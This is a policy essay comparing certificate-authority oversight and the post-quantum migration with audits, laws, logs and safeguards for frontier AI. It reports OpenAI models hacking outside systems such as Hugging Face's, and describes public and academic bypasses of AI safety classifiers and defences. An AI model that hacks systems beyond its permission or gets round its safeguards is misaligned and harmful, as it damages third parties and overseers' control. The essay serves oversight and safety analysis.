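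Hash functions make the list append-only. The log computes a fingerprint of each certificate, hashes the fingerprints in pairs, and repeats this with the results until one fingerprint represents the whole list. The log regularly signs and publishes this top fingerprint, which would change if anyone altered or deleted an old entry. Proving that a certificate is in a list of a billion entries takes only about 30 fingerprints, because 2^30 is roughly a billion. A similar short proof shows that today's list is yesterday's with new entries at the end. A dishonest operator could still show different lists to different people, so Chrome requires receipts from logs with separate operators, and people who compare the signed top fingerprints would discover the discrepancy.

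A bank can now get an email whenever any CA in the world issues a certificate in its name. Researchers can search everything a CA has issued for rule violations, and because each certificate carries the CA's signature, the CA cannot plausibly deny issuing it. A CA gains nothing by keeping a bad certificate out of the logs, because browsers that require logging will reject it. Chrome applied this requirement to all certificates issued after April 2018, Apple followed that October, and Firefox did so only in 2025. The logs do reduce privacy somewhat, because they reveal the names of internal servers and unannounced products.

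The logs shorten the time before somebody notices a bad certificate, though they don't prevent one. DigiNotar's fake Google certificate lasted seven weeks. In September 2015 staff at Symantec, then one of the largest CAs, made a test certificate for google.com without asking Google. Google found it in the logs and announced the discovery within four days. Symantec said it had made 23 such test certificates. Google found more after a few minutes of searching, and Symantec's recount added 164 for registered domains and 2,458 for unregistered ones. Google then ordered Symantec to log every new certificate from June 2016, almost two years before other CAs had to.

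### WoSign's false dates

Ryan Sleevi of Google warned in 2014 that a CA could evade a ban on new SHA-1 certificates by backdating them. The Chinese CA WoSign did this. Mozilla opened a public investigation in August 2016 after several complaints, including one that WoSign had issued a certificate for GitHub's main domain to a man who controlled only a subdomain.

Volunteers on Mozilla's mailing list found dozens of WoSign SHA-1 certificates dated December 2015, just before the ban on issuing them. An unusual number were dated the same Sunday. A few contained log receipts from January 2016, so WoSign must have made them after the ban began. The volunteers also established that WoSign had bought the Israeli CA StartCom and had not told Mozilla, although the rules required it to.

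Mozilla and Google stopped accepting new certificates from both companies after 21 October 2016, but temporarily let existing ones keep working. This cut-off also relied on the date the CA entered, so Mozilla warned that any more backdating would lead to immediate and complete removal. Apple chose a safer test and accepted only certificates already in public logs by 19 September. Mozilla also stopped accepting audits by Ernst & Young's Hong Kong office, which had audited WoSign and missed the violations.

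### Symantec and Entrust

In January 2017 Andrew Ayer, the engineer who had opposed Worldpay's SHA-1 exception, found more certificates in the logs that Symantec had issued for names whose owners had never asked for them. Symantec traced 127 bad certificates to a Korean partner that it allowed to check applicants on its behalf. Google concluded that Symantec had supervised four such partners too little, and that nobody could rely on at least 30,000 certificates. Symantec called that figure exaggerated. Google was counting certificates that might have skipped the proper checks, while Symantec's 127 were ones it had identified as bad. The logs could not show how many had skipped the checks, because a certificate looks the same whether or not anyone checked the applicant.

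Google could not remove Symantec overnight as it had removed DigiNotar, because Symantec's brands had issued about 30% of all valid certificates in 2015. It agreed on a schedule that gave site owners more than a year to replace their certificates.

| Date | Change in Chrome |
|---|---|
| December 2017 | New certificates under Symantec's brands have to come from another CA's systems |
| April 2018 | Chrome rejects certificates that Symantec issued before June 2016 |
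| October 2018 | Chrome rejects everything else from Symantec's old systems |

Browsers stopped trusting Symantec's oldest certificates first because they were issued before Symantec had to log every certificate, so they were more likely to include undetected mistakes. Mozilla postponed its final step by about two months when it found that more than 1% of the top million sites still had not replaced their Symantec certificates.

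In March 2024 it emerged that Entrust had issued more than 26,000 certificates without a required link to its policies. No break-in or uncontrolled partner was involved, and the omission was harmless, since one of the CA/Browser Forum's rulebooks required the link and another discouraged it. But the rules gave Entrust five days to revoke the certificates, and it resisted because revocation would disrupt its customers. After similar incidents in 2020, it had promised to revoke on time. Certificate authorities publish their incident reports on Mozilla's public bug tracker, so anyone could compare that promise with what Entrust did.

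Losing Chrome's trust was a severe penalty for omitting a link from certificates. The argument for it is that a CA that will not revoke harmless certificates on time may also delay revoking dangerous ones. In June 2024 Google announced that Chrome would reject Entrust certificates first logged after 31 October, a cut-off it later moved to 11 November. The cut-off relied on the timestamps in log receipts, so Entrust could not evade it by backdating certificates. Certificates logged earlier worked until they expired, so site owners could replace them at the usual time.

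| CA | How outsiders found out | What became of the business |
|---|---|---|
| DigiNotar | One Gmail user's question | Bankrupt on 20 September 2011, about three weeks later |
| WoSign and StartCom | Public logs and volunteers' research | StartCom closed; WoSign resold other CAs' certificates |
| Symantec | Public logs | Sold to the CA DigiCert for $950 million and a stake of about 30% |
| Entrust | Public incident reports and logs | Sold its public certificate business to the CA Sectigo in 2025 |

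Auditors had examined all of these CAs but did not prevent the failures. Browser makers still require audits because the logs show only what a CA produces, so they would not have exposed a problem like DigiNotar's weak password.

### The White House Accord

AI companies are now at about the stage certificate authorities had reached before 2011. Audits are on the way, but there is no public record to check them against. On 29 September 2026 the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's name for AI) with President Trump. Microsoft and Amazon, the two largest cloud providers, did not sign.

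*US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reproduces the one-page text, in which each company promises to monitor its models' abilities and alignment, especially around cybersecurity and biological and chemical threats, and to have an internal team check that the monitoring works. An outside auditor or evaluator then assesses the same controls, and an independent board committee receives the reports.

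The Accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies met the administration's AI task force. According to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, each company agreed to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls by 31 December, and to have minimum internal standards for those controls by 31 January 2027. The companies will only "aim" to have the board committee meet by the end of January.

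The auditors are due a month before the standards, which each company will write for itself. Auditors have no deadline for finishing, and the Accord sets no test they must apply. Duball notes in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the White House announced no means of enforcement. Trump called the pact "morally binding" and praised the companies' self-policing.

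Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the Accord only "a start". The CA/Browser Forum's Baseline Requirements gained force only because browser makers enforced them, and the Accord has no equivalent enforcer, though its text mentions possible future laws. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the AI auditors. Her firm sells AI audits and would gain from stricter rules for auditors, but the question is a good one, since Mozilla had to answer it in WoSign's case.

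### Three state laws

California, New York and Illinois have passed AI safety laws that carry penalties. Most of the duties fall on a "large frontier developer", meaning a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue that has trained a model using more than 10^26 computing operations. All three laws require these companies to publish a safety framework describing how they assess and limit catastrophic risks, and to report critical safety incidents to the state. Illinois's SB-315 passed the state House 110 to 0 and the Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*.

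| | California: SB-53 | New York: RAISE Act | Illinois: SB-315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Time to report an incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if the threat is imminent | 72 hours | 72 hours, or 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent |
| Mandatory outside audit | None | None | Annual, from 2028 |
| Highest fine | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

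Under California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.15*, a company can also be liable for breaking its own framework. This makes public promises enforceable, but it gives cautious companies a reason to promise less. Only the state's Attorney General can sue. According to a California Assembly analysis, amendments to the bill cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million and narrowed some categories of reportable incident to cover only those that cause actual harm. The narrower categories are most likely to exclude near misses, which would give the earliest warning.

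Illinois goes furthest in checking compliance. Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) explains that an auditor will check a developer's internal controls and its compliance with the Act. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) adds that the law has rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest and on publishing their reports. But an audit of whether a developer wrote and followed its procedures is close to the kind DigiNotar passed.

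### Who notices, how fast, and at what cost

Anyone with an internet connection can search the certificate logs, which is how Google and Ayer found Symantec's unauthorised certificates. An outsider can see whether an AI developer has published a framework, but generally cannot see whether the developer follows it. The public depends on the company, its staff and any auditor it hires for that information.

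Staff may be the best source of information about compliance failures. On the day the companies signed the Accord, the New York Times reported, citing internal emails, that OpenAI executives had dismissed safety warnings months before its models hacked outside systems, including those of the model host Hugging Face. No audit or mandatory report had made this public. Illinois will require an anonymous channel for employees' concerns, with monthly updates to the person who reported and quarterly summaries to directors. New York's law has no whistleblower protections.

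The reporting deadlines look short compared with the seven months it took to expose WoSign's backdating, but they start only when the developer learns of an incident, so a company that monitors its models poorly has less to report and more time to report it. Illinois's first audits are also more than a year away.

The difference in penalties is larger still. A $1 million fine is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company that qualifies as a large frontier developer. The largest developers earn far more, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion in new funding in September. Fines for multiple violations would add up, but a developer can pay them and keep selling, whereas a CA that loses browsers' trust loses almost all its business.

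Private lawsuits could cost companies more than fines. A class action over the Hugging Face break-in alleges that OpenAI violated California's computer fraud law. Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center argues that only strong liability and regulation, along with a change in the race between companies, would reduce the risks. People can sue without being gatekeepers, but lawsuits are slow and usually begin after somebody has been harmed.

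Heavier penalties also hurt customers. Browser makers removed a small CA in days but needed about a year and a half to remove Symantec, and a few AI developers supply a bigger share of their market than Symantec did of its own. An immediate ban on one of them would cut off hospitals and software companies that had done nothing wrong, so a threat to impose one may not be credible. The approach taken with Entrust would transfer better. For example, a government buyer could refuse a developer's new models from a given date while its agencies kept using the ones they had. The developer would lose future sales, and the agencies would have time to move.

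### What better audits would involve

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal, attempts to design audits that would catch more than DigiNotar's did. Under its definition of an audit, outside experts with secure access to confidential information check a developer's safety and security claims, and whether its systems and practices meet relevant standards. That information can include the model's internals, training records, use of computing power and interviews with staff. The audit would cover the whole company, because a model can cause harm while the developer is still using it internally.

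The proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels, which express how much confidence an audit justifies:

| Level | What it offers | Status |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of current practice; auditors rely heavily on what the company gives them | Recommended baseline for all frontier AI |
| 2 | More confidential information, less reliance on the company's word, and a view of risks across the company | Near-term goal for the leading developers |
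| 3 | Fewer assumptions taken on trust, across more of the company | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

These levels would make the Accord's promises easier to judge. "We have hired an auditor" could mean a consultant read some documents, whereas a Level 2 audit would mean roughly the same thing at every company. But the level that would rule out a company lying to its overseer, as WoSign did, does not yet exist for AI.

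The proposal also deals with audits going out of date. Each finding would state the conditions under which it holds and would lapse automatically when they changed. A new release or a serious incident would prompt another review, and automated tools would monitor whatever changes daily. This would take much more work than an annual visit, and there are few qualified auditors to do it.

It is harder to fix the conflict of interest that arises when a developer chooses and pays its auditor, because the developer can prefer a lenient one. The proposal would require developers and auditors to disclose their financial ties, stop companies from shopping for favourable auditors, and make people wait before moving between auditing and industry. It also recommends a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, modelled on the US board that has overseen company auditors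 since the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. Many of the proposal's contributors work for groups that evaluate or audit AI, so they too have an interest in demand for audits. DLA Piper (2026) describes a related proposal for the federal government to license the organisations that audit frontier developers, and a Virginia law that directs officials to study the idea.

The proposal argues that transparency alone cannot justify trust in these companies, because many important details are rightly confidential and need an expert to interpret. The history of certificates mostly supports this, since the logs never made audits unnecessary. But audits alone worked poorly for CAs, and the proposal would be stronger if some of the evidence its auditors rely on were also public.

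### What a public log could record for AI

Developers could log each model version before release. A developer would submit the model's safety report and a fingerprint of its weights file, and the log would return a dated receipt. The fingerprint reveals nothing useful about the weights, but an auditor could later use it to confirm that the model they tested was the one the developer had logged. The receipt would prove that the report existed on the day of release. Illinois requires developers to publish such a report before or when they release a model, so the receipt would also settle disputes about timing.

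A customer still could not tell whether the server was running the logged model. CT avoids this problem because the browser receives the certificate itself. Customers of a hosted model have to trust either the host or special hardware that can attest to the software it is running. The developer would also have to log the filters and instructions around the model, because it can change them without changing the weights.

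Safety frameworks are easier to log because they are already public. A log would keep every version and expose any quiet edit. It could also list each audit, with the auditor's name, the assurance level and the date the findings expire, while the full report stayed confidential. Google's Go programming language offers a working example for agent tools. Since 2019, Google has kept a public log of fingerprints of Go packages, which lets programmers confirm that they received the same code as everyone else. A similar log would not have stopped the MCP email server that began copying users' messages, but it would have recorded which version each user should have received and when the code changed.

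Secrecy does the most damage when it covers incident reports. California exempts them from its public records law, and Illinois amended its freedom of information law to exempt specified information. Publishing a report may reveal a weakness that the developer has not fixed, and companies may report less if every report makes the news. Software firms handle the first problem by publishing details after a fix, often within 90 days. A state agency could log a fingerprint of each report on arrival and publish the text later, so nobody could rewrite it unnoticed in the meantime. Underreporting is harder to prevent, but certificate authorities do explain their mistakes in public, as required, because browser makers punish concealment more severely than error.

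A public log could do little to help check a model's behaviour. A certificate that breaks the rules contains the evidence, such as a forbidden hash function or a name the customer doesn't own. But a model fails in private conversations, and publishing them could expose users or spread dangerous answers. Publishing test questions would let developers train their models to pass. Auditors therefore have to keep the conversations and questions private, and their tests have the limits that Seth and Sankarapu describe.

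Any of these logs would be incomplete unless somebody refused models missing from it, because an AI developer with something to hide would leave its model out. Certificate authorities log their certificates because browsers reject unlogged ones. Cloud companies could similarly require a receipt showing that a model has been logged before they host it. They would not have to judge whether the model was safe, and they could apply the same check to their own models as to competitors'.

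## Changing course when the threat changes: the post-quantum migration in 2026

NIST published its final timetable for the post-quantum migration on 27 October 2026, after almost two years of drafting. The US government then revealed that AI companies had found weaknesses in cryptography that the internet already uses, and on 3 December NIST announced that a faster timetable would follow. The plan changed in a week, on evidence that almost nobody had seen, whereas the evidence against SHA-1 built up over twelve years in papers that anyone could read.

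### How the dates moved

NIST's November 2024 draft would have deprecated the smallest approved RSA and elliptic-curve keys after 2030 and disallowed all sizes after 2035. In the final version, Moody and colleagues kept the 2035 date but deprecated all sizes after 2030, as Ivezic (2026) explains in *NIST IR 8547 Final*. The 2030 deprecation therefore covers the 256-bit curves that protect most web traffic, which the draft would not have restricted until 2035. NIST (2026) offered the report to technology suppliers as well as agencies as a basis for their own plans.

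Some large companies were already ahead of it. On 7 April, Cloudflare (2026) announced that it would finish its whole migration by 2029, the year Google had also chosen. Techzine's *Cloudflare accelerates post-quantum roadmap* traces the decision to research by Google and the company Oratomic, which suggested that a quantum computer able to break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography might arrive sooner than expected, perhaps by the end of the decade.

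In June President Trump signed Executive Order 14412, which requires agencies to move their most sensitive systems to post-quantum key exchange by the end of 2030 and post-quantum signatures by the end of 2031. The order also provides for rules on contractors. The White House's instructions to agencies give other systems until 2035, so Otto's description of the order as moving the federal deadline from 2035 to 2030 is true only of the sensitive systems.

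The December announcements had a different cause. The NSA told operators of national security systems to speed up their migration immediately, citing discoveries that AI companies had reported. The next day Cloudflare (2026) brought its own deadline forward by two years and gave AI-accelerated research as the reason.

| Date | Who acted | Target |
|---|---|---|
| November 2024 | NIST (draft) | Disallow all RSA and elliptic-curve keys after 2035 |
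| April 2026 | Cloudflare, after Google | Finish by 2029 |
| June 2026 | President Trump | Sensitive federal systems: key exchange by the end of 2030, signatures by the end of 2031 |
| 27 October 2026 | NIST (final) | Deprecate all sizes after 2030, disallow them after 2035 |
| 2 December 2026 | NSA | National security systems: speed up at once |
| 3 December 2026 | Cloudflare | Finish by the end of 2027 |
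| 3 December 2026 | NIST | A faster timetable, not yet dated |
| 5 December 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI | Finish their own systems in the first half of 2027 |

The deadlines for RSA, card payments and the EU AI Act moved later, which rewarded firms that had waited. The post-quantum deadlines moved earlier, so a firm that had counted on a delay now has less time than it planned. Moving them earlier may do more to make future deadlines credible than any penalty would.

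The companies' dates are weaker commitments than they look, though. Cloudflare's target binds only Cloudflare, and nobody will punish it for finishing in 2028. NIST's dates bind agencies and their suppliers, which is partly why NIST needs longer to change them.

### Why key exchange moved faster than signatures

An attacker can record encrypted traffic today and decrypt it once he has the means, but forging a signature helps him only while somebody still relies on that signature. Engineers therefore started with key exchange, the part of a TLS connection in which the two sides agree on a secret. This was also easier than replacing signatures, because only the browser and the server have to change.

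Google turned on post-quantum encryption by default in desktop Chrome in April 2024, and Apple did the same across its devices in autumn 2025. By December 2026 it covered 73% of connections from human visitors to Cloudflare, up from about two-thirds in April, according to GeekRadar's *Cloudflare is speeding up its post-quantum upgrade. Website identity is next* (2026). That figure covers the connection between the visitor and Cloudflare, but excludes the onward connection to the site's own server and most of the private networks where the old equipment is.

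Those connections still use the old algorithms to prove a website's identity. Replacing them involves the CAs, the transparency logs, the root programmes and every device that checks a certificate. The new signatures are also much larger, which Cloudflare says has slowed their adoption.

At the start of each new connection, a browser typically receives two public keys and five signatures: one on the site's certificate, one on the CA's intermediate certificate, two in the log receipts and one that the server makes for that connection. With a common elliptic-curve algorithm, each of these seven items takes 64 bytes, for a total of 448. With the smallest version of ML-DSA, NIST's main new signature algorithm, each signature takes 2,420 bytes and each public key takes 1,312. The total becomes 5 × 2,420 + 2 × 1,312 = 14,724 bytes, about 33 times as much.

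Merkle Tree Certificates avoid most of this by using the same structure as the transparency logs. A CA puts a large batch of certificates into one list and signs only a fingerprint of the whole list. The browser gets the signed fingerprint in advance, through its maker's updates. The website then sends one public key, one signature of its own and a short proof that its certificate is in the list. For a list of a billion certificates, the proof takes about 960 bytes, so the total is 1,312 + 2,420 + 960 = 4,692 bytes. A browser that has not updated lately needs a longer version with more signatures. Public logging is built in, since a certificate outside the list has no such proof.

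Google's Chrome team said in early 2026 that it had no immediate plan to accept ordinary certificates with post-quantum signatures and would develop a new certificate format instead. *Post-quantum website certificates from Cloudflare are scheduled for early 2027* (Zorz, 2026) reports that Cloudflare is becoming a certificate authority to issue the new certificates from early 2027 and has applied to four root programmes.

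A bank that gets a post-quantum certificate in 2027 will still be open to impersonation until browsers stop accepting the old kind from anyone, as was true of SHA-1 certificates. Valsorda (2026) writes in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory* that authentication in general is secure only once a system trusts no vulnerable keys. Post-quantum key exchange protects each connection that uses it from being recorded and decrypted later, so it could spread without a deadline, but signatures need a date on which browsers refuse the old ones.

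### The government as a customer

From 1 January 2027, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from the NSA's approved list, CNSA 2.0. The NSA issued its December advisory 30 days before that date and addressed it to both vendors and operators. Ryan Hurst, who writes the Unmitigated Risk blog, thinks this deadline explains much of the urgency. Hurst (2026), *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, points out that an intelligence agency or military command may have to keep equipment running for decades.

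A government purchasing rule also affects what other customers can buy, because a firewall maker would rather build one product than separate versions for the Pentagon and for banks. Rules for contractors reach further, to companies whose own business has nothing to do with encryption. Neither kind of rule does much about equipment the government already owns. For that equipment, NIST published guidance in October on which sensitive systems agencies should convert first (Coker, 2026, *NIST Publishes Guidance to Meet Federal Post-Quantum Deadlines*).

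Agencies also depend on laboratories because they may buy only validated cryptography, and the queue for validation has been long. According to Ivezic, NIST's final report confirmed that products combining old and new key exchange can be validated. Without that confirmation, an agency could not easily have bought the combination that browsers already use.

The NSA's record as an adviser somewhat weakens its influence. Steven Bellovin of Columbia University recounts that record in *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (SMBlog, 2026). In 2005 the agency urged everyone to move from RSA to elliptic curves. In 2015, worried about quantum computers, it told those who had not yet moved not to spend much on doing so. In December 2026 it flagged many elliptic curves but still accepted RSA with keys of at least 3,072 bits. A vendor that ignored the 2005 advice saved the cost of one migration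 and still has an algorithm the NSA tolerates as a stopgap.

Each piece of advice was reasonable when the NSA gave it. But a buyer that names one algorithm commits its suppliers to it, and may have to reverse that choice within ten years. The problem is worse for AI buyers, since nobody expects a particular filter to last that long. A government contract for an AI model could instead require the supplier to replace a failed safeguard within a set number of days and to demonstrate once a year that it can.

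### Acting on evidence that outsiders could not see

In their joint statement of 2 December, the NSA, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and the White House cyber office said that American AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography in use, but that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". They named no companies or algorithms. In a separate release, the NSA called the discoveries, taken together with quantum computing, a significant threat.

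Amazon, Anthropic, Apple, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Oracle endorsed the guidance the same day in a statement that was two sentences long, according to YAC News' *NSA tells national security system operators to move to post-quantum cryptography immediately* (2026). Matthew Prince, Cloudflare's chief executive, confirmed that the government had briefed his company and wrote, "Yes, it's a big deal." *Tech giants join U.S. in urgent encryption warning* (Sabin and Olson, 2026) reports that he told administrators to assume RSA and elliptic curves were both affected.

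Three days later Anthropic and OpenAI identified themselves as the source. They explained in a joint statement (Anthropic, 2026) that researchers at each company had found the weaknesses separately while testing unreleased models. The flaws are in the underlying mathematics and do not affect NIST's post-quantum standards. The companies would not publish their methods.

Outsiders had to work from hints. On the day the advisory appeared, Valsorda, who maintains the cryptography library of the Go programming language, compared it with earlier NSA guidance. The agency had told operators to list any elliptic curves other than two large ones and had left RSA off the list. He concluded that the common 256-bit curves were "likely broken or significantly weaker than we thought". Hurst drew less from the list, because the NSA had already preferred those large curves and long RSA keys in earlier guidance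 and would probably have named them anyway. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, agreed that an algorithm's absence from the NSA's list does not make it insecure, but he too found something odd in what the agency had flagged.

The wording cannot settle this, but Hurst observed that every reading led to the same action, which is probably the main reason companies followed so quickly. They were going to migrate anyway, so if the warning turned out to be exaggerated, they would have spent extra to hurry, but the work itself would not have been wasted.

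The choice of replacement algorithms also mattered. Dual EC gave people reason to doubt the NSA's word, but the NSA had designed Dual EC itself, while the algorithms it recommended in December had survived years of public attack in an open competition. Even a false alarm would have pushed people towards algorithms that outsiders had checked. The NSA also dropped its long-standing resistance to running old and new key exchange together, so users who distrusted the new algorithm could keep the old one alongside it. Several of the companies also had a commercial reason to agree, because they sell the upgraded services.

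Others thought most organisations could take their time. Bellovin noted on SMBlog that the NSA has secrets to keep for 75 years or more, while few people need their shopping history protected for that long. Otto reported that Richard Horne, head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, told organisations with sensitive data to speed up but recommended "a measured approach" for most users. The experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption but still wanted businesses to move quickly. *Tech Giants Unite Behind US Warning Over Quantum Encryption Threat* (Paoletto, 2026) quotes the cryptographer Edoardo Persichetti, who called such a warning from the NSA "quite rare".

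The sharpest criticism was of the secrecy. In *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, Soghoian (2026) complains that NIST, which is responsible for the civilian standards, published one short statement that named no algorithms, while the people who knew more could not talk. He fears a rushed upgrade without the years of testing that preceded the year 2000 date change, and notes that hasty network changes can take down important systems. He wants the government to brief independent cryptographers and let them speak, and to have NIST rather than the NSA speak for it publicly.

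NIST (2026) did say that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards, which mattered most to anyone about to install them. But administrators with both old RSA and elliptic-curve equipment, at a hospital for example, could not tell which to replace first unless someone on staff could read the advisory as Valsorda did. Naming the algorithm would have shown attackers where to look, but if Valsorda is right, skilled attackers worked that out from the advisory within hours, and the secrecy mostly confused everybody else.

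### Insurance against a faulty replacement

The new algorithms can fail as well. On 30 November, two days before the NSA's advisory, Anthropic published work by unreleased Claude models on the mathematics behind ML-KEM and ML-DSA. Both algorithms rely on problems about lattices (regular grids of points in many dimensions) with extra structure that makes the algorithms faster. Anthropic's result exploits that structure but needs a quantum computer, and Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that it weakens the mathematics only slightly.

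Anthropic had shown the work to several outside cryptographers on 16 November, so their assessment was ready on the day of publication. The Cryptography Incident Review Group's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) estimates that using the findings to attack even the smallest versions of the standards would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations. For comparison, the observable universe has roughly 2^266 atoms. Previously known attacks would take far fewer operations, but they are also infeasible.

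The result matters because enlarging each structured component of the lattice would add much less protection against quantum computers than cryptographers had believed. ML-KEM and ML-DSA get stronger by adding more components of a fixed size, so the result does not apply to them directly. CIRG expects others to improve the result soon and does not know whether the improvements will ever threaten the standards. Ryan (2026), in *Answering your questions about Anthropic's lattice cryptography results*, also found that the current result does not break them. Anthropic is "somewhat less confident" in the mathematics over the long run.

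A hybrid scheme protects traffic even if the new algorithm turns out to be weak, because an attacker has to break the old key exchange as well. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare tested an early post-quantum algorithm called SIKE on real connections, paired with the elliptic-curve exchange X25519. In 2022 researchers broke SIKE in about an hour on one processor core, but X25519 still protected the test traffic.

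In the key exchange that browsers use, including X25519 alongside ML-KEM adds only 32 bytes to the browser's message, compared with 1,184 for the ML-KEM part. The NSA had objected to the added complexity.

But X25519 is one of the 256-bit curves that Valsorda suspects. If he is right, the familiar hybrid of X25519 and ML-KEM still protects against quantum attack through ML-KEM, but it offers less protection than people assumed if ML-KEM fails. CIRG therefore recommends combining schemes with different mathematical foundations, choosing the highest security level an application can handle, and standardising more alternatives even if they are slower.

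Few alternatives to the main post-quantum standards are ready. Bureaucracy Times' *The Government Wants You to Hurry. The Backup Plan Isn't Built* (2026) points out that the main standards for key exchange and signatures rely on the same family of mathematics, and that NIST has not finished HQC, the backup for key exchange. SLH-DSA, a backup for signatures, has existed since 2024 and relies only on hash functions, but its smallest signatures take 7,856 bytes, more than three times as many as the smallest from ML-DSA, the main signature standard.

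Crypto agility covers the case in which every algorithm in the hybrid fails. TLS is a good example of how to build it. The IETF published TLS 1.3 in 2018 with no post-quantum algorithm. The protocol refers to each key exchange by a number in a public list, so engineers added the hybrid by registering number 4588, without writing a new version of TLS. In November 2024, Google replaced a draft version of ML-KEM in Chrome with the incompatible final version in a single browser release, and probably few users noticed.

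Agility also increases the risk of downgrade attacks, so it has to include a quick way to disable algorithms. It takes money too, and Chris Hickman of Keyfactor, which sells certificate management, told Otto that the work would be hardest for critical infrastructure and other organisations short of funds and staff.

### AI safeguards that fail before the rollout ends

An AI safety mechanism is more likely than a cryptographic algorithm to fail during its rollout. In February 2025, Anthropic invited the public to try to bypass a demonstration of its weapons classifiers. Within a week, four participants had bypassed them on all eight test questions. That October, Milad Nasr, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues tested twelve published defences for language models, most of which had originally been reported to stop nearly all attacks. Their attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most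 of the twelve.

A rule that gave the industry two years to install any one of those defences would have left everybody running a defence that did not work. A coordinator who expects this can keep the list of approved mechanisms separate from the rule that requires one, as cryptography does. The law would state the duty and the test, and a technical body would keep the list and could change it in weeks. Legislators may dislike handing over that much authority. Firms will ask for notice of changes, so the body would need a shorter notice period for replacing a broken mechanism than for making an ordinary improvement.

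Filters are easier to replace as well as easier to mandate. A developer can update a filter without changing the model or its customers' software, whereas changing the refusals that come from training means retraining and retesting the model.

Layered safeguards are the AI counterpart of a hybrid scheme. Suppose training makes a model refuse 95% of dangerous requests, and a separate filter stops 95% of the rest. One request in 400 gets through. If every request that gets past the model also gets past the filter, one in 20 gets through, the same as with no filter. The layers therefore need different weaknesses, just as CIRG wants hybrids to combine different mathematics. A filter trained on the model's own judgements may well miss the same requests. Neither figure would hold for long against a determined person, who would retry until something worked.

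Layered safeguards seem to slow attackers down. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, reported in December 2025 that it had got around the safeguards of every system it tried. But between two models released six months apart, the time experts needed to get around the safeguards against biological misuse rose from about ten minutes to more than seven hours. Seven hours won't stop a determined group, but it will discourage many people and give the developer a chance to detect the attempt through monitoring.

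The agencies could warn people off one algorithm because a better one had been ready since 2024, but a government that learned of a general way around AI safeguards might have no replacement to recommend. Firms would need a stopgap agreed beforehand, just as the NSA could fall back on RSA and large elliptic curves. For instance, they could restrict the affected subject to customers they have identified, or withdraw the feature until a new filter is ready. They would also find an unexplained warning harder to follow, because no AI developer has already budgeted for the change as Cloudflare had.

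### Which warning channels exist

Anyone who finds such a weakness needs a way to tell the affected firms before making it public. This is more pressing in AI than in cryptography, because a trick that works on one company's model often works on its rivals' models, and using it may take no special equipment. Several existing channels partly meet this need.

| Channel | Who warns whom | What it carries |
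|---|---|---|
| AI labs' reports on cryptography, 2026 | Anthropic and OpenAI to the US government | The weaknesses behind the December advisory |
| Government testing institutes in the US and UK | Evaluators to the developer they test | Flaws in a model or its safeguards |
| Frontier Model Forum agreement, March 2025 | Member companies to one another | Vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities |
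| CISA's AI playbook, January 2025 | Companies and agencies, voluntarily | Security incidents involving AI |
| State laws and the EU AI Act | Developers to regulators | Serious incidents, usually after the event |

The testing institutes have the best public record. In 2025 the US institute, part of NIST, found two security flaws in an OpenAI agent, and OpenAI fixed them within one business day. Government testers also found a weakness in Anthropic's classifiers that led the company to redesign them rather than patch that one flaw. In both cases, an evaluator warned one developer, which could act alone.

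The Forum's agreement is the only entry in the table meant for warnings between competitors. Its members are large, mostly American companies. Alibaba, whose Qwen models thousands of developers build on, is not a member. Members keep what they exchange confidential, so outsiders can't judge how well the agreement works. Companies that share warnings also want legal protection. A 2015 US law shields firms that exchange information about cyber threats from some lawsuits and antitrust claims, but Congress let it lapse for six weeks in autumn 2025 before extending it temporarily.

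The cryptography channel worked in that two competing companies, OpenAI and Anthropic, reported their findings promptly and agreed with the government on what to publish. They also restricted access to the findings and strengthened the safeguards that stop their models from helping to develop new attacks. Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, took their statement as a strong sign that no collapse was imminent.

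Soghoian cites a Reuters report of 6 December that the NSA had shut down the labs' AI research on cryptography and had proposed rules for any future work, including security clearances and a "first look" at the findings. This may discourage the next company from reporting a weakness. The NSA breaks codes as well as protecting them, and it runs the secretariat for the US government's procedure for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for spying. A company that reports a weakness to the NSA therefore cannot be sure that the aim will be to fix it. The agencies had some reason to want control, since a leaked attack on widely used encryption would be valuable to any foreign intelligence service.

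A civilian institute is the better recipient for reports of AI safeguard bypasses, because its only use for a bypass is to get it closed. It would need the legal right to warn every developer likely to be affected, including foreign ones, without naming the company that reported the bypass. CIRG asks AI labs to report which systems resisted attack, what the researchers tried and how much effort they spent, and the same channel could carry this information. A developer choosing a new filter would learn more from it than from another report of a failure.

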